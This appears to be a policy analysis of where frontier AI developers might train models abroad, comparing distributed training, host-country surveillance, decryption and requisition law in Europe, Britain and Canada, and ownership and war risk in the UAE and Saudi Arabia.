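The sites have to exchange a lot of data. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, produces 2 terabytes of corrections per step. A link carrying 10 terabits a second could send them in 1.6 seconds. If a step takes 20 seconds, that delay is tolerable, and engineers can shorten it somewhat by sending early results while the chips are still working. Distance adds little delay, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

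Companies already split training between sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, and Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so they can work on the same model. Sites can exchange data less often with DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before the groups share results. Eight groups matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, although the models were thousands of times smaller than today's largest. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because remote sites can run the current model on practice tasks and send back mainly text.

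Developers may have to split their largest training runs across several sites anyway. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use the equivalent of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, while Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million. A single large site is still simpler to run, because the slowest site in a group holds back the others and a broken cable between sites can interrupt them all.

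A frontier developer that spreads a training run across several sites can make, say, four requests for 500 MW instead of one for 2 GW, though the run still needs at least as much electricity in total. That makes Norway and Sweden more useful to the developer, and the United States too, because many American grids that could not supply 2 GW could supply 500 MW.

The legal effects depend on whether the sites are all in one country, as they would be in a run split between Texas and Indiana. Splitting a run between Norway, Sweden and France puts a complete, readable copy of the weights in each country. The developer could instead give each site only some of the model's layers, so that no country contained the whole model. But the sites would have to exchange data throughout every training step, and if one government switched off its site, the others could not continue without the missing layers.

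## Europe, Britain and Canada: what host-country law can compel

On electricity alone, France, Sweden and Canada are among the strongest candidates outside the United States. But building in any of them gives that country's police, ministers and intelligence services legal ways to access the machines. A developer can compare countries by asking five questions about each. Can the state compel a company to hand over stored data? Can it compel technical help in secret? Do its intelligence services collect cross-border cable traffic in bulk? Can it requisition a site in an emergency? Who reviews these orders?

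All eight countries compared here can compel access to stored data. Police investigating a crime can search a building and seize disks, or get an order that makes a company produce files, and these powers cover model weights and code if they are evidence. The countries' laws differ more when the files are encrypted or when an intelligence service wants them outside a criminal case.

### Britain's secret notices

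British police can order people to unlock data that officers have lawfully seized. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, someone who has the key and refuses can go to prison for up to two years, or five in a national-security case. An American developer that keeps its keys in California avoids most of this risk, unless an engineer in London can retrieve them.

British ministers have wider powers under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. The home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which orders it to build or keep the ability to help with future warrants. The notice can require the company to remove encryption applied by the company or someone acting for it. A notice lasts two years and can be renewed, and the company may not reveal that it has received one.

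Only postal and telecommunications operators can receive these notices, but Part 9 of the Act defines "telecommunications operator" broadly. The term includes anyone who controls a system in the United Kingdom for transmitting communications, and data of any kind counts as a communication. A cloud company almost certainly qualifies. A developer that runs its own cluster may also qualify, because its chips send data to one another over a network.

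If the cloud company encrypts the weights, the home secretary can serve it with a notice requiring it to be able to decrypt them, and the developer may never find out. The home secretary would have to serve the notice on the developer if the developer encrypted the weights itself.

An agency needs a separate warrant to obtain data, because the notice doesn't provide any. The most suitable one for weights is probably an equipment interference warrant, which lets the agency hack a machine to obtain any information on it and can oblige an operator to help. Judicial Commissioners, who are serving or former senior judges, must approve both the notice and the warrant. They review only whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable.

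A foreign site is only partly outside this system. The home secretary can serve a technical capability notice on a company abroad and require it to act abroad. But British courts can enforce the notice against that company only if it relates to interception or to communications data (records of who communicated, when and how). A notice that relates only to hacking can therefore be enforced against a company in Britain but not against one in Norway.

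The UK government can also issue an operator a national security notice requiring it to provide "services or facilities" that help an intelligence service work more effectively or help the authorities deal with an emergency. Taken literally, that wording could cover time on a training cluster. The government must pay part of the cost. It may not use a notice mainly to obtain something that needs a warrant, so a notice would be a poor way to get the weights.

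A company can ask the minister to review either kind of notice and need not comply with the disputed part during the review. However, it must not make changes in that time that would reduce its ability to help. That could stop an operator from introducing stronger encryption, and perhaps from helping its customer move the model abroad.

GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, also intercepts cable traffic in bulk, under warrants aimed at the communications of people outside the British Islands (the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man). In an emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers requisition property by regulation, with or without compensation. The regulations lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case.

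### The order to Apple

In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its Advanced Data Protection feature to British users. The feature keeps the encryption keys for an iCloud account on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the contents even with a warrant. The Washington Post had reported that Apple was under a secret British order. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that Apple seems to have complied by withdrawing the feature.

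The case went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Its judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), write that the government first wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then America's Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

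On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. It rejected the argument that confirming this would harm national security, because "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The notice's contents remain secret. The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The anoni.net review *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that users outside Britain could still turn the feature on in late November.

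Apple could withdraw one feature in one country and keep selling phones there. But a developer with a gigawatt of chips in Northumberland could only comply, challenge the order in a largely closed court, or stop using the site.

Apple also had help from the American government, though that help proved unreliable. In July 2025 a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office would have to back down because the order annoyed the American vice-president. By October, British officials were saying that Washington had stopped pressing the issue. Secrecy made it harder for Apple to seek help elsewhere. Two members of Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let the company brief the vice-president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

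### Sweden, Norway and Iceland

Sweden has an unusually open law on cable interception. A 2008 statute lets the country's signals-intelligence agency, the FRA, search traffic in cables that cross the border. Companies that own these cables must carry the signals to handover points. The FRA needs permission from the Foreign Intelligence Court and may collect only for listed purposes, such as tracking foreign military threats, terrorism and weapons proliferation. It may not collect messages between a sender and a recipient who are both in Sweden.

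In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Sweden could run such a system but found its safeguards inadequate. One fault was that the law did not require the FRA to consider people's privacy before sharing material with foreign partners. A developer therefore has to consider who might receive the collected data, as well as who collects it.

Norway has a similar system under its Intelligence Service Act of 2020. Communications companies must give the military intelligence service access to cross-border traffic and keep the arrangement confidential. The service can store metadata, the records of who communicated with whom and when, for up to 18 months. It needs approval from Oslo District Court to search this metadata, and a parliamentary oversight committee monitors its work.

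Cable collection is less of a threat to a training site than to a messaging service, because the weights can stay in the building when a run uses a single site. A run split between Norway, Sweden and France is more exposed, since it sends terabytes of weight updates across borders at every step. The developer would need to encrypt those links with keys that no cable company holds.

Norwegian criminal procedure may matter more to a site operator. During a search, police can order anyone who deals with a computer system to give them the information they need to get into it. If the operator's Norwegian administrators can reach decrypted weights, the police can require them to provide access. In 2019 Norway's Supreme Court also let police searching music service Tidal's Oslo offices copy data the company stored abroad. A company's Norwegian office can therefore expose its files in other countries,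 much as an American office can under the CLOUD Act.

Neither Sweden nor Norway appears to have a power as general as Britain's technical capability notice. Swedish courts can let investigators secretly read data from a suspect's device or account, but only for a suspected crime or a recognised security threat. The duty to help with cable collection falls on communications companies and cable owners, so it probably doesn't cover a data centre that merely buys a connection. But since 2025 Norway has regulated data centres directly, requiring their operators to register with the communications authority and meet security standards.

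Sweden and Norway can both requisition property in wartime. Sweden's Requisition Act of 1978 takes effect automatically if the country is at war, and the government can activate it when war threatens. It allows the state to use buildings and take ownership of equipment, with compensation for the owners. Norway's armed forces have comparable powers under a 1951 law.

Iceland has no army, no foreign intelligence service and no published law for collecting cable traffic in bulk. Police usually need a court order for intrusive measures, and the constitution requires full compensation if the state takes property. Iceland probably has the least intrusive legal system of the eight, but it does not have enough electricity for a frontier site.

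### Switzerland and Proton's departure

Swiss law makes it difficult for foreign governments to approach companies directly. Article 271 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to perform official acts for a foreign state in Switzerland without permission. A company that hands customer data directly to a foreign prosecutor may be committing this crime, according to *Schweizer Tech-Unternehmen dürfen Kundendaten direkt an EU-Strafverfolgungsbehörden herausgeben* (Steiger, 2026). A Swiss operator that received an American warrant would therefore have a stronger reason to refuse than most European companies.

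Swiss law gives less protection from the Swiss government. Since 2017 the intelligence service has been able to search cross-border cable traffic with approval from the Federal Administrative Court. In late 2025 the court ruled that this system violated fundamental rights, partly because it did not sufficiently protect journalists' sources and lawyers' conversations with clients. The court gave the government five years to fix the law. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen* (2025) reports that the service accepted the ruling and that the government planned to consult on new rules from October 2026. Parliament is meanwhile considering wider powers for the service, which both chambers have supported in principle, according to Diemer's *Ständerat sagt «Ja, aber» zu mehr Kompetenzen für Nachrichtendienst* (2026).

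A separate proposal has already prompted Proton to move AI servers out of Switzerland. In January 2025 the government published changes to its surveillance ordinance that would extend duties from telephone companies to many online services. According to Heise's *Proton relocates parts of its infrastructure from Switzerland*, services with more than 5,000 users would have to identify their customers. Rights groups also object to the rules on keeping traffic data.

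In response, Proton, a Geneva company that sells encrypted email, began moving most of its physical infrastructure abroad. It started with its AI chatbot, Lumo, whose servers are in Germany, and is building facilities in Norway for 100 million Swiss francs. Proton said it did not want "all of our immovable server infrastructure stuck in the country" if the changes passed, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Proton refuses to be 'held hostage' by controversial Swiss surveillance law*. The reform was still in dispute in September 2026.

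Proton moved from a country with bulk cable collection to two others that also have it. The move makes sense because Proton objected to having to identify users and store their data, which would undermine its main product. A training site has no such users, so the proposed ordinance would hardly affect it unless the developer also served a chatbot from there. Proton could move before the proposal became law because its installations were small compared with a frontier site, whose owner could not leave so quickly.

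Swiss requisition powers are also broad. When the government calls up troops for active service, everyone must make movable and immovable property available to the army on request.

### France and Germany

France has the best electricity supply in Europe for a frontier site, but French law also allows the intelligence services to use surveillance to defend or promote the country's major economic, industrial and scientific interests. Collecting a foreign laboratory's training methods could plausibly fall within that purpose. France has not adopted a ban on commercial spying in the same terms as America's 2022 executive order, though such a ban is hard to verify from outside.

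France's prime minister authorises most surveillance, including the collection of international communications from cables. An independent commission, the CNCTR, gives opinions and inspects the intelligence services' work, and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, hears complaints. If the prime minister wants to use a domestic surveillance technique despite the commission's objection, the court must normally rule first.

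French law also requires a company that supplies an encryption service to give authorised agents the means to decrypt data within 72 hours, unless it shows that it can't. In criminal cases, a person who knows the key to data used in an offence and refuses to provide it faces up to three years in prison. An operator that never had the developer's keys has a good defence against both demands.

France's requisition power is the easiest of the eight to trigger. Since a 2023 reform, the Council of Ministers can requisition people, companies, goods and services, even without a war, to meet a "present or foreseeable" threat to activities essential to the nation. In principle, the government could take over a training site's electricity or chips, and it would owe the owner compensation.

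Germany's surveillance rules are changing. In 2020 its Constitutional Court ruled that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, must respect the basic rights of foreigners abroad. Parliament responded by banning economic espionage and creating an Independent Control Council, whose judges approve the BND's bulk collection. Telecommunications companies must help with collection and keep it secret.

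On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed what Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, had called the "largest" reform of German intelligence law (Hausding, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, 2026). It is meant to strengthen both the BND and the domestic intelligence service. In August the cabinet had also proposed letting the two services take active countermeasures (Rhein-Zeitung, *Kabinett will Nachrichtendiensten aktive Abwehr erlauben*, 2026). A developer considering Germany needs advice on the new text, because guides written before November describe the old system.

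In an emergency, a law from the 1950s lets German authorities requisition buildings and equipment for defence. The government has also used energy law to put the German subsidiaries of Rosneft, a Russian state oil company, under the control of the federal network regulator. It did so in September 2022 because it feared for fuel supplies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A developer from a friendly country has little reason to expect the same treatment, but the case shows how quickly a foreign owner can lose control of a site when relations break down.

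### Canada's lawful-access bill

Canadian police can already get court orders for stored data and orders that make a company help carry out a warrant. Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, would also require electronic service providers to maintain the ability to help. The House of Commons passed it on 18 June 2026. The Senate passed it with amendments on 3 December, by 58 votes to 6, so the bill has gone back to the House and is not yet law.

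Part 2 of the bill would let the government impose technical obligations on providers by regulation or ministerial order. Critics fear these could include weakening encryption. According to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), another anoni.net review, the public-safety ministry replied that the bill does not require backdoors and that providers could decline a demand that would create a systemic vulnerability.

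Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to write that assurance into the bill, barring the use of Part 2 to make a provider decrypt data or weaken its protection. The Senate rejected it by 49 votes to 13. Senator Tony Dean opposed it as both unnecessary and harmful to police work, according to *I Obviously Believe It Can*, a law professor's critical account (Geist, 2026). If the ministry is right about the bill, it would have given up very little by accepting the amendment, so the vote gives a developer some reason to doubt the assurance.

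Supporters also argued that the decryption clause copies an American law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. Geist replies that the American law applies to telecommunications carriers and excludes messaging services, which C-22 would cover. The messaging company Signal has told both chambers that it would rather leave Canada than compromise its service.

The most useful amendment to Bill C-22 for a data-centre operator would require ministers to be satisfied that every obligation is necessary and proportionate. A Senate committee added it over the objections of the bill's sponsor (Geist, 2026, *Doubling Down on Metadata*), and the government may ask the House to remove it. The House text lets the government require providers to keep metadata for up to six months (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Canada Bill C-22*), but a training site produces little metadata that would interest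 the police.

The bill's definition of a provider matters more. An earlier version, Bill C-2 of 2025, covered any service that stores or processes electronic information and does business in Canada. If the final Act keeps that definition, it would cover a company renting out a training cluster in Alberta.

Canada's signals-intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, may collect foreign intelligence in bulk from global networks. A minister authorises the collection, and the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve it. The agency may not direct this work at Canadians or at anyone in Canada, which should protect staff at a developer's Alberta site better than their colleagues in San Francisco.

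Canada's Emergencies Act lets the government take control of property and services in an international emergency or a war, subject to a vote in Parliament. Courts can review its use afterwards. In 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably when it invoked the Act against protesting truck drivers in 2022.

### Orders that cross European borders

Prosecutors in other European Union countries can also demand data held at a site in one member state. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, a prosecutor or judge in Spain can send an order for data directly to a cloud company's representative in France. The company normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever it keeps the data. It can face a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover if it refuses. The regulation binds every member state except Denmark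 and covers foreign companies that offer services in the EU.

The process has safeguards. Only a judge or court can issue an order for content, and the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. In many cases the issuing authority must also notify the country where the company has its representative, and that country can refuse the order on limited grounds. The company does not have to decrypt anything. If the data belongs to a business customer, the authority should normally send the order to the customer. It may go to the cloud company instead only if it can't identify the customer or if approaching the customer would harm the investigation. A developer that rents its machines is therefore more likely to hear about the order.

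Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Britain are outside the system, but their companies with customers in the EU may still have to answer such orders. Steiger reports that Swiss companies can now apply for a special permit to answer them without breaking Article 271.

The EU's GDPR also restricts foreign orders for personal data, and a company that obeys one in breach of Article 48 risks a fine of up to 4 percent of its turnover. Model weights may not be personal data, but in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer could use this to argue that Article 48 protects its weights, but it would then have to accept that data-protection law governs the whole model.

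The EU's Data Act gives operators a better argument. Since September 2025, Article 32 has required cloud companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if that would break European law. It allows disclosure under an international agreement, or if the foreign legal system meets certain standards, such as requiring specific orders and letting a court review them. American warrants might meet those standards. Neither law stops an American judge from pressuring an American parent company, so both protect data best when the operator has no American business.

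### What the Commission can demand under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission access to models to check that they comply with the law and do not create serious risks. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents that the developer of a general-purpose model must keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission can fine a developer that supplies wrong or incomplete information.

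Article 92 also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. It may do this to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access through the model's programming interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording doesn't mention weights but seems broad enough to include supervised access to them.

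These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on general-purpose models began. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. Commission staff must protect trade secrets, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fines.

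These duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they train it. A developer that trains in Texas must answer the Commission if it sells in Germany. Training in France generally does not trigger the duties if the model is sold only in America, because the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could therefore avoid Articles 91 and 92 only by giving up European customers, which few frontier developers would consider.

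### The EU's plan for sovereign clouds

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which could change which operators a developer in Europe can use. The European Parliament's research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) attributes the proposal to Europe's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on American companies for almost every major layer of software. The Commission fears that this dependence gives foreign governments and suppliers too much influence over European public services.

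The proposal would sort cloud services for the public sector into four "assurance levels" and require governments to assess the risks before buying them. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) argues that American providers can't legally meet the standards because the CLOUD Act can force them to disclose data. In Peters (2026), *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, calls the plan discriminatory and warns that it could fragment the market.

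Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the rules will preserve the status quo. Its reasons include that the rules treat dependence as an information-security problem and that their legal threshold, "the preservation of public order", is too narrow to cover some public-sector work. Both criticisms may be partly right if American companies cannot meet the highest level's requirements but few public bodies have to buy at that level.

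A more practical objection is that strict rules would cut European governments off from the best AI. The strongest models are American, and their developers sell them largely through American clouds. A ministry required to use a European cloud might have to settle for an open-weight model some months behind. Supporters can answer that relying on American models is also risky. Because of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026, European users lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, though no European law was involved.

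The proposal governs what public bodies buy, so it would not stop an American developer from training in Europe. It could indirectly help a developer that wants an operator outside American jurisdiction, because government contracts may help more European cloud companies grow large enough to run a frontier site. Parliament and the member states are still negotiating the text, so it is too early to plan a site around it.

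### The eight countries compared

The table leaves out the AI Act, which applies according to where a developer sells its models, and the e-Evidence Regulation, which adds prosecutors from other EU states to the lists for Sweden, France and Germany. Britain has the most far-reaching law on secret orders to operators, and its expensive electricity gives a developer who mainly fears such orders little reason to accept the risk. Sweden looks better than France on legal grounds, because its intelligence law has narrower purposes and its requisition law applies only in war or under the threat of war. France has more electricity where developers need it, so a developer choosing between the two has to weigh a faster start against Sweden's legal advantages.

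| Country | Stored data | Secret technical help | Bulk cable collection | Emergency requisition | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, including keys | Yes, even from some companies abroad | Yes | Yes, by emergency regulations | Judicial Commissioners and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal |
| Sweden | Yes | Mainly from communications companies | Yes | Yes, in war or when war threatens | Ordinary courts and the Foreign Intelligence Court |
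| Norway | Yes, and staff must help police log in | Mainly from communications companies | Yes | Yes, for the armed forces | Ordinary courts and a parliamentary committee |
| Iceland | Yes | In criminal cases | No published law for it | Only with full compensation | Ordinary courts |
| Switzerland | Yes | Mainly from communications companies | Yes, under a law the government must fix | Yes, when troops are on active service | Federal Administrative Court |
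| France | Yes, including keys | Yes, including decryption within 72 hours | Yes | Yes, for a foreseeable threat | CNCTR and the Conseil d'État |
| Germany | Yes | Yes, from telecommunications companies | Yes | Yes, for defence | Ordinary courts and the Independent Control Council, before the 2026 reform |
| Canada | Yes | With a court order now, more widely under Bill C-22 | The law allows it | Yes, in a declared emergency | Ordinary courts and the Intelligence Commissioner |

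## The Gulf and Asia: host-country law and war risk

A company that receives an order in Sweden or Canada can usually ask a judge or an independent commissioner to review it. Independent review is much weaker in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where members of the ruling families also control the companies that build the largest data centres. For a developer there, the landlord, one of the investors and the official asking for access may all answer to the same person.

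### State power and ownership in the Gulf

In the UAE, public prosecutors can search premises and seize computers during a criminal investigation. They need the Attorney General's approval to intercept communications, but don't need a judge's. The State Security Agency operates under a 2003 law that the government has never officially published, according to human-rights groups, so a developer's lawyers can't determine the limits of the agency's powers. The 2021 data-protection law exempts government data and the personal data that security and judicial authorities hold.

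Gabriela Knaul, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, visited the United Arab Emirates in 2014 and concluded that the executive had de facto control of the courts. The financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi are a partial exception, with their own commercial law and English-language courts. Many of the judges come from Britain and other common-law countries. A developer could choose one of these courts to hear disputes over its lease. But federal criminal law still applies inside the zones, so this choice would not stop a prosecutor from seizing the machines.

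G42, an Emirati AI firm, is leading the Abu Dhabi campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company with a stake in OpenAI. Semafor's *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit* (2026) reports that MGX has also invested in Anthropic and xAI.

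Sheikh Tahnoun therefore has an unusual number of ways to pressure a tenant without a legal order. He also has a lot to lose. A developer that caught G42 copying its weights would probably leave, the American government could stop the supply of chips, and MGX's investments might suffer. These incentives protect a tenant while the UAE is on good terms with Washington, but they would be weaker if the two had already fallen out.

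Saudi Arabia concentrates power even more. Its Attorney General can authorise interception without a judge, and the Presidency of State Security answers to the king. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is prime minister and chairs the Public Investment Fund, the state fund that owns the AI company Humain. He also chairs Humain and the authority that promotes AI and enforces the data-protection law. A developer renting from Humain that complained about it to this authority would be asking one organisation chaired by the crown prince to act against another.

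Saudi law allows the state to take private property only in the public interest and with fair compensation. But in November 2017 the authorities detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel. The Attorney General later said that settlements had brought the state more than $100 billion in property, shares and cash. Most of the detainees never had a public trial. The campaign mainly targeted Saudis and is a poor guide to how the government would treat an American AI company, but it suggests that the courts would do little to stop a seizure.

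The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* gives Humain's target as 1.9 GW by 2030. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (الاقتصادية, 2026) reports that the company eventually plans more than 6 GW and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Saudi Arabia has proposed letting some data centres operate under foreign law.

### What the American agreements require

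The American and Emirati governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1 GW data centre as the first part of a 5 GW campus, under a new agreement, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The computing power was for American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments said they would jointly regulate access to it.

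The UAE promised to align its national-security rules with America's and to stop American chips from reaching unauthorised users. It also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. According to Reuters, the UAE had to cut its AI ties with China. G42 had already started cutting its own before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

Press reports at the time of the visit described a preliminary plan for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The first licences were much smaller. In November 2025, Commerce allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That many chips would need perhaps 50 to 100 megawatts, so neither licence was enough for a frontier training site. American companies, including Microsoft, received separate licences for their own projects. Microsoft has committed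 $15.2 billion to the UAE, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*.

The US Commerce Department said only that G42 and Humain had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. American law keeps export-licence applications confidential, and the two governments do not appear to have published their full agreement. Outsiders therefore can't tell who employs the guards, whether Emirati officials may inspect the machines, or whether a tenant may remove its chips in a crisis. The licence holder must know its conditions, so a developer can ask to see them before signing a lease.

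The terms may also change. The Trump administration later gave the UAE the same access to the best chips as European countries, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a republished Wall Street Journal article. A later president could reverse that decision while a site still depends on a steady supply of replacement chips. Democrats in Congress have already objected to MGX's use of a digital currency from the Trump family's crypto company for a $2 billion investment in 2025, so they might give the agreement a hostile review if they came to power.

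### The Iranian strikes

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones attacked data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The company said drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Brookings adds that the attacks cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage.

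AWS divides each cloud region into "availability zones", physically separate data centres that can replace one another after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once. Customers who had spread their systems across zones but not regions therefore lost more than their backup plans allowed for. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), banking, ride-hailing and payment services across the Gulf were down for more than 24 hours.

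Repairs have gone badly. At the end of April, Amazon expected its UAE region to take several more months to recover (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). A week later MongoDB, a database company that uses AWS, told its customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that they could not run, move or back up their systems in Bahrain. In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline.

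Most of the UAE region's customers had by then resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach, according to the AWS notice in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. A developer could similarly protect its weights by regularly saving copies in another country, though that country's government might then have a claim to them.

Backups can't replace lost chips, and on the earlier figures for a 1 GW site, losing a tenth of the IT equipment would cost about $3.2 billion. Six months offline would add $2.7 billion to $3.6 billion if an outage costs as much per month as a delayed opening. The war scenario that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled therefore probably understates the risk to a site that is already full of chips. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, so a developer would need separate cover or a promise of compensation from the landlord.

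Iran then threatened specific companies and sites. In March its Revolutionary Guards declared that facilities linked to 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, were legitimate targets, according to the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社, 2026). On 3 April, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE, the first 1 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus. According to The Next Web (2026), this was the first time the Guards had threatened to destroy a named installation.

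Zolfaghari said Iran would attack if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power stations and desalination plants. A tenant's safety therefore depended partly on an American military decision that neither the tenant nor the UAE controlled. The danger is greater because the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, as two people confirmed to Reuters. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has attacked it during the war.

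### The Abu Dhabi campus since the strikes

In September, six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project, which it had intended to put entirely on one 5 GW campus of about 26 square kilometres. The first phase would go ahead there with extra protection, but the rest would probably be a network of data centres across the country. Officials planned to add interceptors and electronic jammers, and were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. They might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those with military data, inside mountains.

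G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continually reviewed the details for security and resilience. Both accounts could be true if the changes mostly affect later phases. Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and timing.

Dispersing the sites would make it harder for one attack to stop everything, but it would also make the campus less suitable for a single very large training run, because an attacker could cut the cables between sites. Hardening the sites also has limits. The Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSI) notes that AWS designed its physical security mainly to keep out intruders. Brookings warns that stronger buildings and air defences may still not withstand repeated attacks by cheap drones, or keep a site running if its power fails.

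OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant and eventually to take 20 percent of the campus. According to the Wall Street Journal, it had not signed a lease by mid-September and the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making good progress on infrastructure with the UAE. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, including one to use OpenAI's technology across the state oil company. That agreement makes the oil company a customer of OpenAI but does not commit OpenAI to rent a data centre.

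Construction has continued without a public announcement of a lease. On 8 December G42's data-centre company, Khazna, said it had finished the two buildings that will supply the first 200 MW. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, Khazna has begun testing and starting up the equipment in them and is preparing for the next phase.

### The debate over training in the Gulf

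Supporters of building in the Gulf usually begin with power supply. The UAE has gas, solar energy, empty land and a government that can give an AI site priority. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner countered that the United States had more than enough natural gas for the largest clusters, and that the real obstacles were permitting rules and companies' climate commitments.

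Events have partly supported both sides. Khazna finished its first buildings quickly, about 19 months after the announcement and despite a war, but developers have already built much larger sites in the United States. The later phases may also be harder to power. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

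The Gulf's state funds can invest on the scale that a training site needs, which supporters cite as another reason to train there. But a developer can get Gulf money without training in the region, since MGX has bought stakes in American laboratories and the UAE has agreed to finance data centres in the United States. The developer might still have to accept a Gulf site if an investor required one. The war has probably reduced what the funds can spend. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* estimates that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cost Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Kuwait 6.7 million barrels a day of export capacity.

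The Trump administration's main strategic argument for selling chips to the Gulf states was about China. David Sacks, then at the White House, argued in 2025 that if America refused, they would buy from Huawei and build on Chinese technology. He dismissed fears of smuggling on the grounds that modern server racks weigh about two tons and an inspector can count them.

The UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China strengthens this argument, although outsiders can't easily check how fully it has complied. Counting racks would reveal missing hardware, but not whether a thief had copied the weights or a Chinese company had rented computing time under another name. American regulators remained wary. Semafor reports that the chipmaker Cerebras had to delay its stock-market listing, which went ahead in May 2026, because they saw its ties to G42 as a possible security concern.

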